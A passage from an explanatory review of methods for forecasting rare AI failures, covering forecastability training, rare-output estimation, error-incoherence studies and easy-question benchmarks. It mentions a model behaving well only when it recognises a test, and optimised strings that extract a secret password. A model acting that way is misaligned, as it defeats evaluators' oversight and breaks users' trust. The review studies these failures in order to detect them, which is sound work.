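Part of the error is noise from the small number of high scores. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a one-in-1,001 event, but the query that produced it might be one in 300 or one in 5,000. On the logarithmic scale that the line uses, the top scores are on average rarer than the method assumes, which makes the line too steep and the forecast too high. If the tail in the worked example were perfectly straight, the forecast for 10,000 queries would typically be about 0.11 instead of 0.09. This bias is the same for every model, apart from the scale of its scores. A different rule for assigning rarity can remove the bias, but not the random scatter.

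Another part comes from curvature, since the true scores may bend away from the line beyond the tested range. The forecast is too low if they rise faster than the line and too high if they level off. Several of the WildChat scores seem to approach a ceiling, which would explain why their forecasts were too high.

The remaining error arises when the test contains no examples of a dangerous kind of input. Schwarzer and Niekum built such a case with a password game, in which a model is told never to reveal a secret password and each prompt is an attempt to extract it. About 0.32% of the prompts contain a string of characters that an algorithm has optimised to break the model's defences. A test of 44 prompts has about an 87% chance of including none of these, while a deployment of 891 prompts will include about three. A line fitted to the ordinary prompts gives no information about the prompts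 that contain these strings.

Better statistics cannot solve this last problem. If a model's behaviour on common inputs reveals little about its behaviour on rare ones, no forecast based only on the common inputs can predict the rare failures. For example, if the road-sign reader were tested only on pictures without snow, measuring how close it came to misreading each one would not reveal its failure rate in snow.

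### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecaster. Their method, forecastability training, repeatedly splits a large collection of inputs into a small test set and a large simulated deployment. It fits the line to the highest scores in the test set, then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the squared difference between the line's forecast and the highest scores in the simulated deployment.

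Training could reduce the squared error by making dangerous behaviour more common. In an early version without a safeguard, the error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, while the highest probability of revealing the password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The researchers therefore let each score influence training only in the direction that would lower its risk.

With that safeguard, forecastability training cut the squared forecast error of a model with 0.6 billion parameters about 60-fold on passwords it had not trained on. The error is measured in orders of magnitude, so forecasts went from being typically off by a factor of about 57 to being off by a factor of 1.8. Ordinary training against revealing the password reduced the squared error less than 6-fold. In the other main experiment, an agent had to cross a grid while avoiding traps, and rare layouts contained many traps. Forecastability training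 cut the squared error 14-fold, but simply training the agent to score better cut it 15-fold.

The 60-fold figure needs some care because the same training lowered the highest probability of revealing a password by about 40 orders of magnitude. When a probability is that small, a forecast wrong by a factor of 1,000 is still good enough for any practical decision. A version of the method designed to leave the model's risks unchanged is a better test of whether training can make existing failures predictable. It cut the squared error by a factor of 4.4 in the password game and 3.2 on the toxic WildChat prompts.

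Training on a forecast can also damage a model without making the forecast worse. In the first runs on toxic prompts, the errors fell at all four model sizes tested, by large factors at some of them. But the penalty meant to preserve normal behaviour applied at the wrong point in the output, and the models' replies broke down. Three of the trained models gave no usable answer to any of 16 ordinary prompts, and most of their replies were just asterisks. Schwarzer and Niekum do not count these runs as evidence for the method.

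### Failures outside the training distribution

The final tests used new passwords and grids, but these came from the same sources as those used in training, and the attacks on the passwords were of the same kinds. The results therefore show only that training can make a model's response to known kinds of rare input easier to forecast. Training may not do the same for an attack nobody has invented yet.

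One experiment did separate the test from the deployment, drawing test prompts only from the mildest kind of attack and deployment prompts only from other kinds. Before training, this mismatch raised the squared error from 3.08 to 13.83. Training reduced it to 0.46, about as large a relative improvement as without the mismatch. However, the training data had the same mismatch, so it already included examples of the harsher attacks. A developer who has such examples could also put them in the test.

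Theory offers little assurance about shifts in the inputs that nobody anticipates. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of inputs can be almost identical by standard measures and still produce scores that differ by an arbitrarily large amount far enough into the tail. A developer could therefore check that this month's prompts closely resemble last month's and still be wrong about the worst prompt in a billion.

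The results were more encouraging when the researchers varied the measurement instead of the inputs. In a version of the password game with stricter instructions, training also improved the forecasts of five statistical methods that it had not used. The risk score covered only the first token (a word or piece of a word), so the researchers then checked whether the models had merely learned to reveal the password later in the reply. In 8,064 longer replies, the original 4-billion-parameter model revealed it 388 times, and the trained one never did. By the 3/n rule, the upper limit on the trained model's rate is about 1 in 2,700 for prompts like those. The real limit is higher, because there were four replies to each prompt and they were not fully independent.

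### Looking for the rare input

Another approach is to make rare inputs more common in the tests and then correct the estimate, which statisticians call importance sampling. Suppose a model gives an unwanted output only when two particular words appear in two particular places, and each word independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing in its place. The true probability of the output is 1 in 100 million. A tester can instead draw inputs in which each word appears half the time, so that a quarter of them cause the output. These inputs are now 25 million times more common than they really are, so the tester counts each one as one 25-millionth of a failure. The estimate is then about 0.25/25,000,000, or 1 in 100 million, and a few hundred draws are enough to estimate it.

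Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested this idea on small transformers with one, two or four layers. Their task, which they call low-probability estimation, differs from Jones and colleagues' task because the models always choose the most likely next token. The aim is to estimate how often a random input makes the model choose a particular rare token. The true probabilities were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Wu and Hilton measured them by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs, then gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs. If the token never appeared in those runs, the 3/n rule could show only that its probability was below about 1 in 22,000.

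The importance sampling methods identify input changes that would make the rare token more likely, then sample inputs with those changes more often. The version that treats each input position separately did better on the smaller models. The version that accounts for combinations of words did better on the larger ones, probably because larger models' outputs depend more on how words interact.

### Extrapolating from internal activity

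Searching for failures works only if the search can find an input that triggers one. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function that scrambles its input so thoroughly that finding an input with a chosen output is practically impossible. An importance sampler would find no such input and estimate the output's probability as zero. But someone who knows how the function behaves can treat its outputs as random and estimate the probability of any one of them without searching.

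They therefore also tried extrapolating from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. Their main method records the activations just before the output for many inputs, splits each record into two parts, and combines every first part with every second part. It then counts how many of these combinations would produce the rare token. For example, 65,536 records would give about 4.3 billion combinations. The method is valid only if the two parts vary independently, which is not generally true.

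Importance sampling did better than this method in Wu and Hilton's tests, and both did better than random sampling. But they scored the methods only after fitting a correction to each one's estimates, partly because many of the raw estimates were zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that the correction requires knowing some of the true probabilities, which a developer would not have. When they compared the uncorrected estimates on the same tasks, importance sampling often gave exactly zero for the rarest tokens, while the method that recombines activations tended to overestimate.

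Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with many sets of activations, keeps those that come closest to producing the rare token, makes slightly altered copies of them and repeats the process. If one in ten is kept each round and reaching the token takes nine rounds, the estimate is one in a billion. These estimates were closer to the truth on average than those from recombining activations, but they varied more.

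The best method depends on how much worse it is to miss a danger than to raise a false alarm. When both errors count equally, Parulekar and Liu's newer method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied on the two-layer one. Wu and Hilton's scoring rule penalizes underestimates more heavily, with a penalty of 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. Under that rule, recombining activations beat the newer method because it mostly overestimated. Someone deciding whether to release a dangerous system might reasonably prefer recombining activations for the same reason.

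Estimates from artificial activations can count failures that could never happen, because the activations may not correspond to any text that a person could type. Importance sampling avoids this problem by producing a real input for every failure it counts. However, Schwarzer and Niekum warn that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous even during a test. This is a much greater concern for an agent that can delete files than for a model that prints a rare word.

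All these experiments used short strings of randomly chosen tokens, and none of the models had more than four layers. Even the true probabilities were uncertain for the rarest tokens, since 4.3 billion runs produce only about four examples of a one-in-a-billion event.

Wu and Hilton hope that such methods could eventually expose a model that behaves well only when someone is testing it. A developer would choose a distribution broad enough to give every input the model might receive in use some chance of appearing, then estimate the probability of a catastrophic action. That probability could be far smaller than any in these experiments. If a model misbehaved only after one exact sequence of 20 tokens, and each token came at random from a list of 50,000, the chance of drawing that sequence would be about 1 in 10⁹⁴.

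## Do the errors of larger models become more random?

A model that misbehaves only after one exact sequence of tokens would do so every time that sequence appeared, but many failures are less regular. A chatbot may answer a hard question correctly six times out of ten, and nobody can tell from the question alone whether its next answer will be correct. If larger models increasingly fail this way, individual failures could become harder to predict even as the models improve.

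Hägele and colleagues, who argued that more capable models are harder to keep focused on a single goal, measured how much of a model's error repeats from one attempt to the next. Their measure needs careful interpretation because it can rise when a model improves.

### Splitting an error in two

Suppose a model answers the same multiple-choice question many times. Write each answer as a list f, with a 1 for the option it chose and a 0 for each of the others. Let y be the same kind of list for the right answer, and f̄ the average of the model's lists. The error of one answer is the sum of the squared differences between y and f, which is 0 for a right answer and 2 for a wrong one. The average error splits exactly into two parts:

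average of |y − f|² = |y − f̄|² + average of |f̄ − f|²,

where |…|² stands for the sum of squared differences. The first part is the bias (strictly, the squared bias), which is how far the model's average answer lies from the right one. The second is the variance, which is how widely the individual answers scatter around their average. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same error every time, and approaches 1 as the bias becomes a negligible part of the error.

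If the model is right with probability p and otherwise always picks the same wrong option, its bias is 2(1 − p)², its variance is 2p(1 − p), and their sum is 2(1 − p). Dividing the variance by this sum gives an error-incoherence of p.

| Accuracy | Bias | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.9 |

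When accuracy rises from 50% to 90%, total error falls by four-fifths and variance by almost two-thirds, yet error-incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.9. A model that picks one of four options at random also scores 0.5. If it instead gave each option a probability of 25% every time, it would score 0 because its answers would not vary.

Hägele and colleagues calculate error-incoherence for a set of questions by dividing the sum of the variances by the sum of the errors, so a few consistent mistakes can dominate the result. Suppose a model always gives the same wrong answer to one question and gets each of nine others right 90% of the time. Its error-incoherence is 1.62/3.8, or 0.43. If a later model always gets the first question right but does no better on the other nine, its error-incoherence is 0.9. If it instead always gets the nine right but still gives the same wrong answer to the first,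 its error-incoherence is 0. In both cases, the total error is about half the original.

The main results use a version of the measure based on the logarithms of probabilities, which reacts even more sharply to accuracy. The researchers add a small constant to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. With that constant, a model that answers with only a single letter scores almost 1 on any question it usually gets right. If one wrong option is more common than the right answer, the score is about p/(1 − p), where p is the model's accuracy on that question. Improving from 40% to 60% accuracy would therefore raise the score from 0.67 to nearly 1. Hägele and colleagues report similar trends with the squared-error version.

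### The luck of training

Earlier researchers used the same split to study a different source of randomness, the training process. They trained a network several times, with different data or different random starting weights, and measured how much the resulting networks disagreed. The traditional view was that larger models have lower bias but higher variance, because a flexible model can fit chance patterns in its training data.

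Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018), in *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*, found that both bias and variance could fall as networks became wider. At each width, they trained 50 networks with a single hidden layer on different resamplings of the same data. The pattern held even with only 100 training images. The variance due to differences in the data rose slowly with width and then levelled off, while the variance due to random starting weights and other randomness in training fell. In another experiment, 100 networks each learned a wave-shaped curve from 80 noisy points, and the learned curves were much more alike at a width of 10,000 units than at 15.

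Variance may begin to fall only beyond a certain width. In *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2020) trained image networks on separate halves of a collection of 50,000 small photographs. As the networks became wider, the variance rose and then fell, while the bias fell throughout. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled some of the training pictures, the variance rose enough to make the total error rise too before it fell again.

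Depth had the opposite effect on variance, though a small one. Yang and colleagues compared networks with 18, 34 and 50 layers and found that variance increased with depth by around 0.01. Bias fell by more than that, so the deeper networks were usually more accurate. Neal and colleagues had trouble isolating the effect of depth because very deep networks are hard to train. When they chose starting weights to keep signals at a steady size, variance rose slowly with depth, and going from 25 to 200 layers added about 0.1% to the test error.

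These results slightly support the claim that depth makes failures less predictable, but only for someone forecasting a network's errors before training it. Once a developer has released a model, the random effects of its training are fixed. Its answers can still vary from one attempt to the next, but the retraining experiments did not measure that variation.

Yang and colleagues also tested their networks on photographs with noise, blur and other corruptions. Bias and variance both grew, but bias accounted for most of the added error. Similarly, pixelated photographs made D'Amour's 50 copies of an image network differ more from one another, but most of the added error was common to all of them.

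### Thirty answers to every question

Hägele and colleagues kept each model fixed and asked it each question at least 30 times. They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. These models date from 2025, so the results may not hold for current ones.

The tasks included science questions from GPQA, general-knowledge questions from MMLU, and questions about safety, such as whether the model would accept being disconnected. For GPQA and MMLU, the researchers used ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt and sampled three answers with each set. Some of the variance they measured therefore comes from the choice of examples, and a forecaster who knew the prompt could partly account for it.

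The models also attempted each of 500 software repairs from the SWE-bench benchmark 30 times. Unit tests, small programs that each check one piece of behaviour, measured how much of each repair worked. If a model's code passes a unit test with probability p, the error-incoherence for that test is p, as for the multiple-choice question above.

The most consistent finding was that error-incoherence was higher on questions that a model reasoned about for longer. In the software tasks, it also rose with the number of actions. On GPQA, error-incoherence was at almost the same level and rose with reasoning length at almost the same rate in all sizes of Qwen3, although the larger ones were more accurate, and reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

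Models reason longer about harder questions, so this comparison mixes length with difficulty. The models were less accurate on the questions they reasoned about for longer, but that does not explain the result, because on a single question lower accuracy would lower the error-incoherence score. A likelier explanation is that models answer most easy questions correctly every time and consistently give the same wrong answer to a few, whereas their answers to hard questions often vary. Harder tasks cause more mistakes, so one commenter called the finding obvious, but those mistakes could also have been consistent, as when a model gets a law of physics wrong in the same way every time.

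To separate length from difficulty, Hägele and colleagues divided the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half had substantially higher error-incoherence but similar accuracy. The same was true of the software tasks when they split attempts by the number of actions.

Giving models a larger reasoning budget, by contrast, improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that a larger budget gives a model more chance to notice and correct its mistakes. When an attempt runs long without a larger budget, the model may instead be struggling.

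Forecasters can't know how long a model will reason about a question until it has started work. The length of another model's reasoning could provide an earlier estimate, since the models tended to reason longest about the same questions. People's difficulty ratings for the GPQA questions were much less useful for this.

### Easy and hard questions as models grow

To study the effect of model size, Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger models were more accurate in every group, and accuracy improved fastest on the hardest questions. As models grew, their errors on easy questions became more consistent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose, but this trend was noisy.

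The researchers explain the difference by fitting separate scaling laws to bias and variance. Bias fell with model size at a similar rate in every group, while variance fell much more slowly on the hardest questions. Suppose both start at 0.5, and a model with 16 times as many parameters has a quarter of the bias and half the variance. The total error falls from 1 to 0.375, but error-incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.67 because random errors, though fewer, make up a larger share of the total.

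Tests on two other model families, Gemma 3 and Llama 3, gave broadly similar results, except that Llama 3's error-incoherence on MMLU did not trend upwards even for the hardest questions.

In a more controlled experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small transformers with 47,000 to 5 million parameters to imitate an optimiser, here a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface in four dimensions. Each model then took 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points, guided only by its own predictions. The bias was the distance between the lowest point and the average final position, and the variance was the scatter of the final positions. Both fell as the models grew, but bias fell much faster, so error-incoherence rose. They conclude that the models learned the right goal faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

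The variance in this experiment came from different starting points, not from randomness in the models. The models always chose the most likely next digit, so a model that started twice from the same point would follow the same path. A forecaster who could run the model from that point in advance would know where it would end up.

The paper also includes an older survey on intelligence and coherence. Five people ranked 60 entities (animals, humans, institutions and AI models) by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence, meaning how well a single fixed goal would explain their behaviour. The entities judged more intelligent were generally judged less coherent. These rankings reflect people's impressions, and low coherence doesn't imply unpredictability, since an organisation with many goals could still be very predictable.

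### A dispute over a word

The paper originally used "incoherence" for the share of error that is variance. One critic argued that this invited readers to draw conclusions about incoherence in the ordinary sense, in which an agent works against itself or has no stable aim. By the paper's measure, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be almost perfectly incoherent, though it would hardly ever be wrong. A broken program that always printed the same wrong answer would count as perfectly coherent because its errors would have no variance.

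The critic also thought that the paper overstated the effect of size, because in most of the experiments larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones. With Gemma 3 on MMLU, for example, error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest. The small artificial optimisers missed the target because they lacked the ability to reach it, so their errors are weak evidence about whether a very capable system would pursue a harmful goal.

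The researchers accepted part of this criticism. One of them wrote that the term had caused confusion, proposed "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name, and agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results implied for superintelligent systems. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence". In the revised summary, Hägele and colleagues describe an "inconsistent relationship" between a model's intelligence and the incoherence of its errors.

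Another of the researchers replied that developers work hard to reduce total error but make no real effort to control how it divides into bias and variance, so measuring that division is one of the few ways to find out what the remaining failures will look like. Hägele and colleagues still consider their results some evidence that future failures may resemble industrial accidents more than the determined pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry.

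That forecast goes well beyond the data. Measuring bias requires a known right answer, so the experiments mostly cover exams, unit tests and questions with a labelled safe response. A model that behaved well only when it recognised a test would show no bias in the test. The researchers point out that such a model's failures in use would count as bias, because they would consistently produce the same unwanted result. But somebody would have to observe those failures before the bias could be measured.

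A second critic questioned the comparison between long and short attempts at the same question, because a short argument may plausibly support only one or two of the options, while a long one could support any of them. For example, both kinds of attempt might be right 60% of the time, with the wrong answers always B in short attempts and split evenly among B, C and D in long ones. Error-incoherence would then be 0.6 for the short attempts and 0.73 for the long ones. This difference would come from the question, whichever model answered it.

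This is a strong objection to the claim that reasoning for longer makes a model's errors more random. The results for reasoning budgets also count against that claim, since most of the models made slightly more consistent errors when instructed to think longer. The objection matters less for prediction, because an unusually long attempt is a sign that another attempt might give a different answer, whether the cause lies in the model or the question.

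### Longer tasks, more often finished

Some readers found it hard to see how newer models can complete longer and longer tasks if errors become more random the longer a model works.

The best-known measure of this progress comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) defined a model's 50% time horizon as how long skilled people typically need for tasks the model completes half the time. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's original chart showed the horizon of the best models doubling about every four months, and that an update with much longer tasks shows some abilities still growing exponentially. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*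 that these abilities are also getting harder to measure.

The trend in time horizons is more certain than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. It also found that a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Equal multiples of a horizon do not always represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) states that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

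A longer horizon means that models fail less often on tasks of a given length, but it doesn't measure whether the remaining failures are consistent. A model with a 50% success rate would have the same horizon whether it completed half the tasks every time and never completed the others, which would give an error-incoherence of 0, or completed every task half the time, which would give 0.5.

Repeated runs can distinguish these cases, and the evidence from them is mixed. Differences between runs accounted for 42% of the variation in outcomes for Shi and Assunção's old coding agents. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) reports that on Toolathlon, a tool-use benchmark, 22.5% of model-task pairs had mixed outcomes, with some runs succeeding and others failing. In *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 65 of 100 tasks in all three runs, failed 28 in all three,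 and had mixed outcomes on only seven. The 28 tasks it never passed account for 84 failed runs, and the seven mixed tasks for at most 14. DeepSeek-3.2 and GPT-4o each had mixed outcomes on 21 or 22 tasks. Three runs are too few to reveal all the variation, since a task with a 90% success rate has a 73% chance of giving the same result three times. Still, these results are evidence against the idea that more capable models generally fail more randomly.

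Models also have weaknesses that persist across many attempts. METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. After those failures, one could predict that the next design would probably be no good without knowing how it would go wrong.

Users often need far more than a 50% chance of success. If a model with a 50% horizon of 24 hours had the same risk of failing in every hour of human work, it would complete one-hour tasks 97% of the time, but would reach 99% only on tasks of about 21 minutes or less. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring one would take many more tasks, and very short ones, for which reliable human times are hard to get.

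### Forecasting errors that do not repeat

Chance variation in an outcome limits how well anyone can forecast it from the question alone. When an answer is scored as right or wrong, its variance is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that it is right. This is also the lowest Brier score that a forecaster who knows only p can expect, which is why the limit was 0.21 for the coin that landed heads 70% of the time. The limit is 0.25 for a model that is right half the time and 0.09 for one that is right 90% of the time. The second model's next answer is easier to predict, even though its error-incoherence is higher.

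Failures are harder to find in advance when they are more random. If a model always gets a question wrong, one test is enough to reveal the problem. If it fails one time in ten, a single test will probably miss the problem, and a developer needs about 30 attempts for a 96% chance of seeing it. Engineers may also struggle to reproduce such a failure when they try to fix it.

Repeating the question also helps because a model is more likely to be wrong when its attempts disagree. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) examined how consistently four models behaved when they worked on the same question several times. Answers were more often correct when behaviour was more consistent. After allowing for the difficulty of the question, this link was clear for Gemini 3 Pro, weak for GPT-5 and Llama 3.1, and absent for Claude, which was consistently correct on 68% of the questions and so left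 little variation to explain.

A developer can also remove some random errors by combining answers. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the group size, and the bias stayed the same. For the model that is right 90% of the time, averaging nine answers would cut the variance from 0.18 to 0.02. If the errors are independent, a majority vote among nine answers would be wrong about once in 1,100 questions of this kind.

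Voting lowers accuracy when a model's most common answer is wrong. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong one 60% of the time, taking the majority of nine answers lowers its accuracy to 27%. The nine answers may also agree enough to look reliable. Adding answers from other models helps only if those models don't make the same mistake.

Random errors are easier to insure against than consistent ones, just as the sign reader's errors were easier to forecast when they were independent than when they came in batches. If 1,000 people ask a chatbot the same question and each answer has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, about 20 people will be misled. If the chatbot instead repeats any mistake to everyone, either all 1,000 will be misled or none will.

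Agents that act in the world gain less from averaging, because they often cannot undo one attempt before making another. A developer can estimate how often an agent deletes the wrong file by running it hundreds of times in a copy of a company's computer system. But on the real system the agent gets one attempt, and the estimate gives only the chance that it will delete the wrong file on that attempt.

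## Do larger models fail where people do not expect it?

A model can fail the same way every time and still surprise people. If a chatbot always gives the same wrong answer to a simple question, anyone who has seen the mistake can predict it will happen again, but everyone else will expect a correct answer, especially after watching the chatbot solve much harder problems. People usually guess what a model can do from how hard a task seems to them, or from how earlier models did on it. If these guesses become unreliable as models grow, larger models could surprise people more often even while making fewer mistakes.

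### Mistakes on easy questions

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023 from OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and BigScience's BLOOM families. The models had to add numbers of up to 100 digits, unscramble anagrams, name the largest city within a given distance of another, answer science questions and transform information, for example by rearranging a schedule. The researchers asked every question in 15 natural phrasings and collected about 4.2 million answers.

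Each question had a difficulty rating from 0 to 100, equal to the percentage of people expected to fail it. Adding 24,427 and 7,120, for example, scored about 35. Each answer was classed as correct, incorrect or avoidant. An avoidant answer could be a refusal or text that did not address the question.

The models generally did worse on questions that people expected to be harder. But they also made mistakes on the easiest questions, and every LLaMA model got less than 60% of those right. The main exception was GPT-4, which was almost perfect on science questions up to medium difficulty. On most tasks, GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly at medium and high difficulty.

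A model would be easiest to use safely if it got everything right up to some level of difficulty and everything wrong beyond it. Zhou and colleagues measured how close each model came to this ideal. Models with extra training to follow instructions were more accurate than those without it, but further from the ideal.

The newer models also avoided fewer questions, with almost no avoidance in GPT-4, and a larger share of their failures were wrong answers. Suppose an old model gets 20% of questions right, avoids 50% and gets 30% wrong, while its successor gets 60% right, avoids 5% and gets 35% wrong. If avoiding a question counts as a failure, wrong answers make up 38% of the old model's failures and 88% of the successor's. Harder questions rarely led to more avoidance. In a separate survey, people who checked the models' answers often accepted wrong ones, except on easy additions and many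 anagrams, where checking is simple.

The untuned models often avoided a question by producing text that could not count as an answer. Training them to follow instructions mostly replaced that text with real answers, right and wrong, so the models lost less caution than it might seem. Size also contributed, because larger untuned models gave more wrong answers than smaller ones. None of the models used the long reasoning or external tools that later became common, so newer models are a better test of whether the problem lasted.

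### Easy questions for newer models

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 prompts that most people can answer, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variants. Every model attempted every prompt six times. The paper then calculated how often a model would succeed at one attempt, and how often it would succeed at all 16 attempts if it tried each of the four prompts in a family four times.

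| Model | One attempt | All 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

Developers' most capable models usually did better than their smaller, faster ones, with exceptions such as Google's mid-range Gemini 4 Neon, which beat its flagship Carbon. So by 2026, models had improved on easy questions too. The best model scored higher than the 90.8% achieved by the people who tried the original prompts with only pen and paper.

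These scores don't measure how often the models fail at easy tasks in general, because the researchers kept a prompt only if at least one model in a panel of mostly older models had failed it. The prompts therefore overrepresent failures, as OpenAI's Challenging Prompts do.

Astra's remaining failures were also quite consistent. If each attempt had an independent 97.8% chance of success, Astra would succeed on all 16 attempts only 70% of the time. It did so 92.4% of the time because most of its errors fell on a few prompts that it almost always got wrong.

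A prompt that makes a model fail can be hard to find, even for someone who has tested close variants of it. For each of the 12 best models, in 61% to 85% of the prompt families where the model failed at all, it failed on only one of the four prompts and solved the other three on every attempt. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) found a similar weakness in how models follow instructions about the number of words to write. GPT-5 followed 96% of these instructions, but only 88% when it also had to follow near-identical versions of the same instruction. For Qwen3-32B, a smaller model, the score fell from 83.1% to 40.0%.

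In Kelly and colleagues' tests, the new models rarely declined to answer. Wrong answers made up 95% of their failures, and refusals about 3%. The low refusal rate is weaker evidence of overconfidence than the 2024 results, because these prompts are easy and harmless, and a good model should answer them all.

### Puzzles that look familiar

Some surprising mistakes are easy to predict once their cause is known. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) changed a few words or numbers in each of 97 well-known puzzles to make the answer obvious.

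One puzzle is whether 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons on an island can all end up the same colour. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. They can't all end up the same, because each meeting subtracts one from two of the counts and adds two to the third, which changes all three remainders after division by 3 in the same way. The remainders start as 1, 0 and 2, so they always stay different. If all 45 chameleons were one colour, the counts would be 45, 0 and 0, and every remainder would be 0.

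The easy version starts with 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. Each purple one can now meet a yellow one, and they all turn maroon.

GPT-4o solved 75.3% of the original puzzles but only 19.6% of the easy versions. OpenAI's newer o3 solved 87.6% and 74.2%. The researchers also rewrote 64 of the easy puzzles in new settings, for example replacing the chameleons with football fans. Every model they tested did better on these than on the easy versions that resembled the famous originals, so the resemblance accounted for at least part of the failure.

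Anyone who knows that a famous puzzle was probably in the training data can predict which altered version a model may get wrong, and often the wrong answer too. Knowing the data was also enough to predict the failure in the asthma case. These errors have become less common but have not disappeared. In the 2026 tests by Kelly and colleagues, about 8% of wrong answers came from solving a familiar version of a question or accepting a false premise.

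### When human difficulty is a poor guide

The kinds of task that are hard for people can differ from those that are hard for models. Kelly and colleagues found that people were least accurate on mathematical and rule-following questions, at 76%, and most accurate on questions about pictures, at 84%. The models scored 98% on the first kind and 83% on the second. Across 19 narrower categories, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings.

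The choice of questions may explain part of this reversal. To make a strong model fail at arithmetic, a question writer may need a long, fiddly calculation that people also get wrong, whereas an ordinary photograph of overlapping keys may be enough to make the same model miscount. Keeping only the questions that models get wrong could therefore make the mathematical questions unusually hard for people.

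But *Artificial Effort* (2026) also found the mismatch among tasks that behavioural economists use in experiments. Models did well at addition, which economists have traditionally considered demanding for people, but struggled to count the zeros in a large grid.

Within one kind of task, what people find hard can still help predict where models fail. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) used code deliberately made hard to read. For four small reasoning models, the correlation between human and model accuracy ranged from 0.30 to 0.47. For models tuned for coding or following instructions, it was close to zero. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) tested 142 people and 46 models on everyday reasoning about causes and found that they made similar errors. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 were more accurate than the people, at 90% and 87% compared with 71%, but their answers resembled people's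 less. What people find hard may therefore predict model failures less well once models outperform people at a task.

Asking a model how hard a question is does not reliably predict whether it will fail. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models rated questions from a graduate economics exam from 1 to 10 without solving them. They could identify the hardest questions, but their ratings of the rest barely tracked whether they answered correctly. A model's internal activity may be a better guide. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) studied 60 models and found that a linear measurement of this activity could recover human difficulty ratings, with a stronger signal in larger models. However, human difficulty ratings help forecast failures only where the model finds the same questions hard.

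### Rating what a question demands

A single difficulty score cannot show that one model is weak at counting and another at law. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) therefore rated questions on 18 scales in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*. The scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, areas of knowledge such as natural science, and features such as how unusual the question is. Each scale runs from 0, meaning the question makes no demand of that kind, to 5 or more. They had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks using written criteria, and its ratings agreed well with those of a small panel of people.

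The researchers then estimated the abilities of 15 models on the same scales. A model with an ability of 4 has an even chance of success at demand level 4. A 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen, for example, had abilities of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. Typical questions in GSM8K, a collection of simple mathematical word problems, have demand levels of only 2 and 1 on those scales. The model got 90.5% of GSM8K right but only 13.3% of a collection of Olympiad problems with demand levels of around 4 and sometimes 5.

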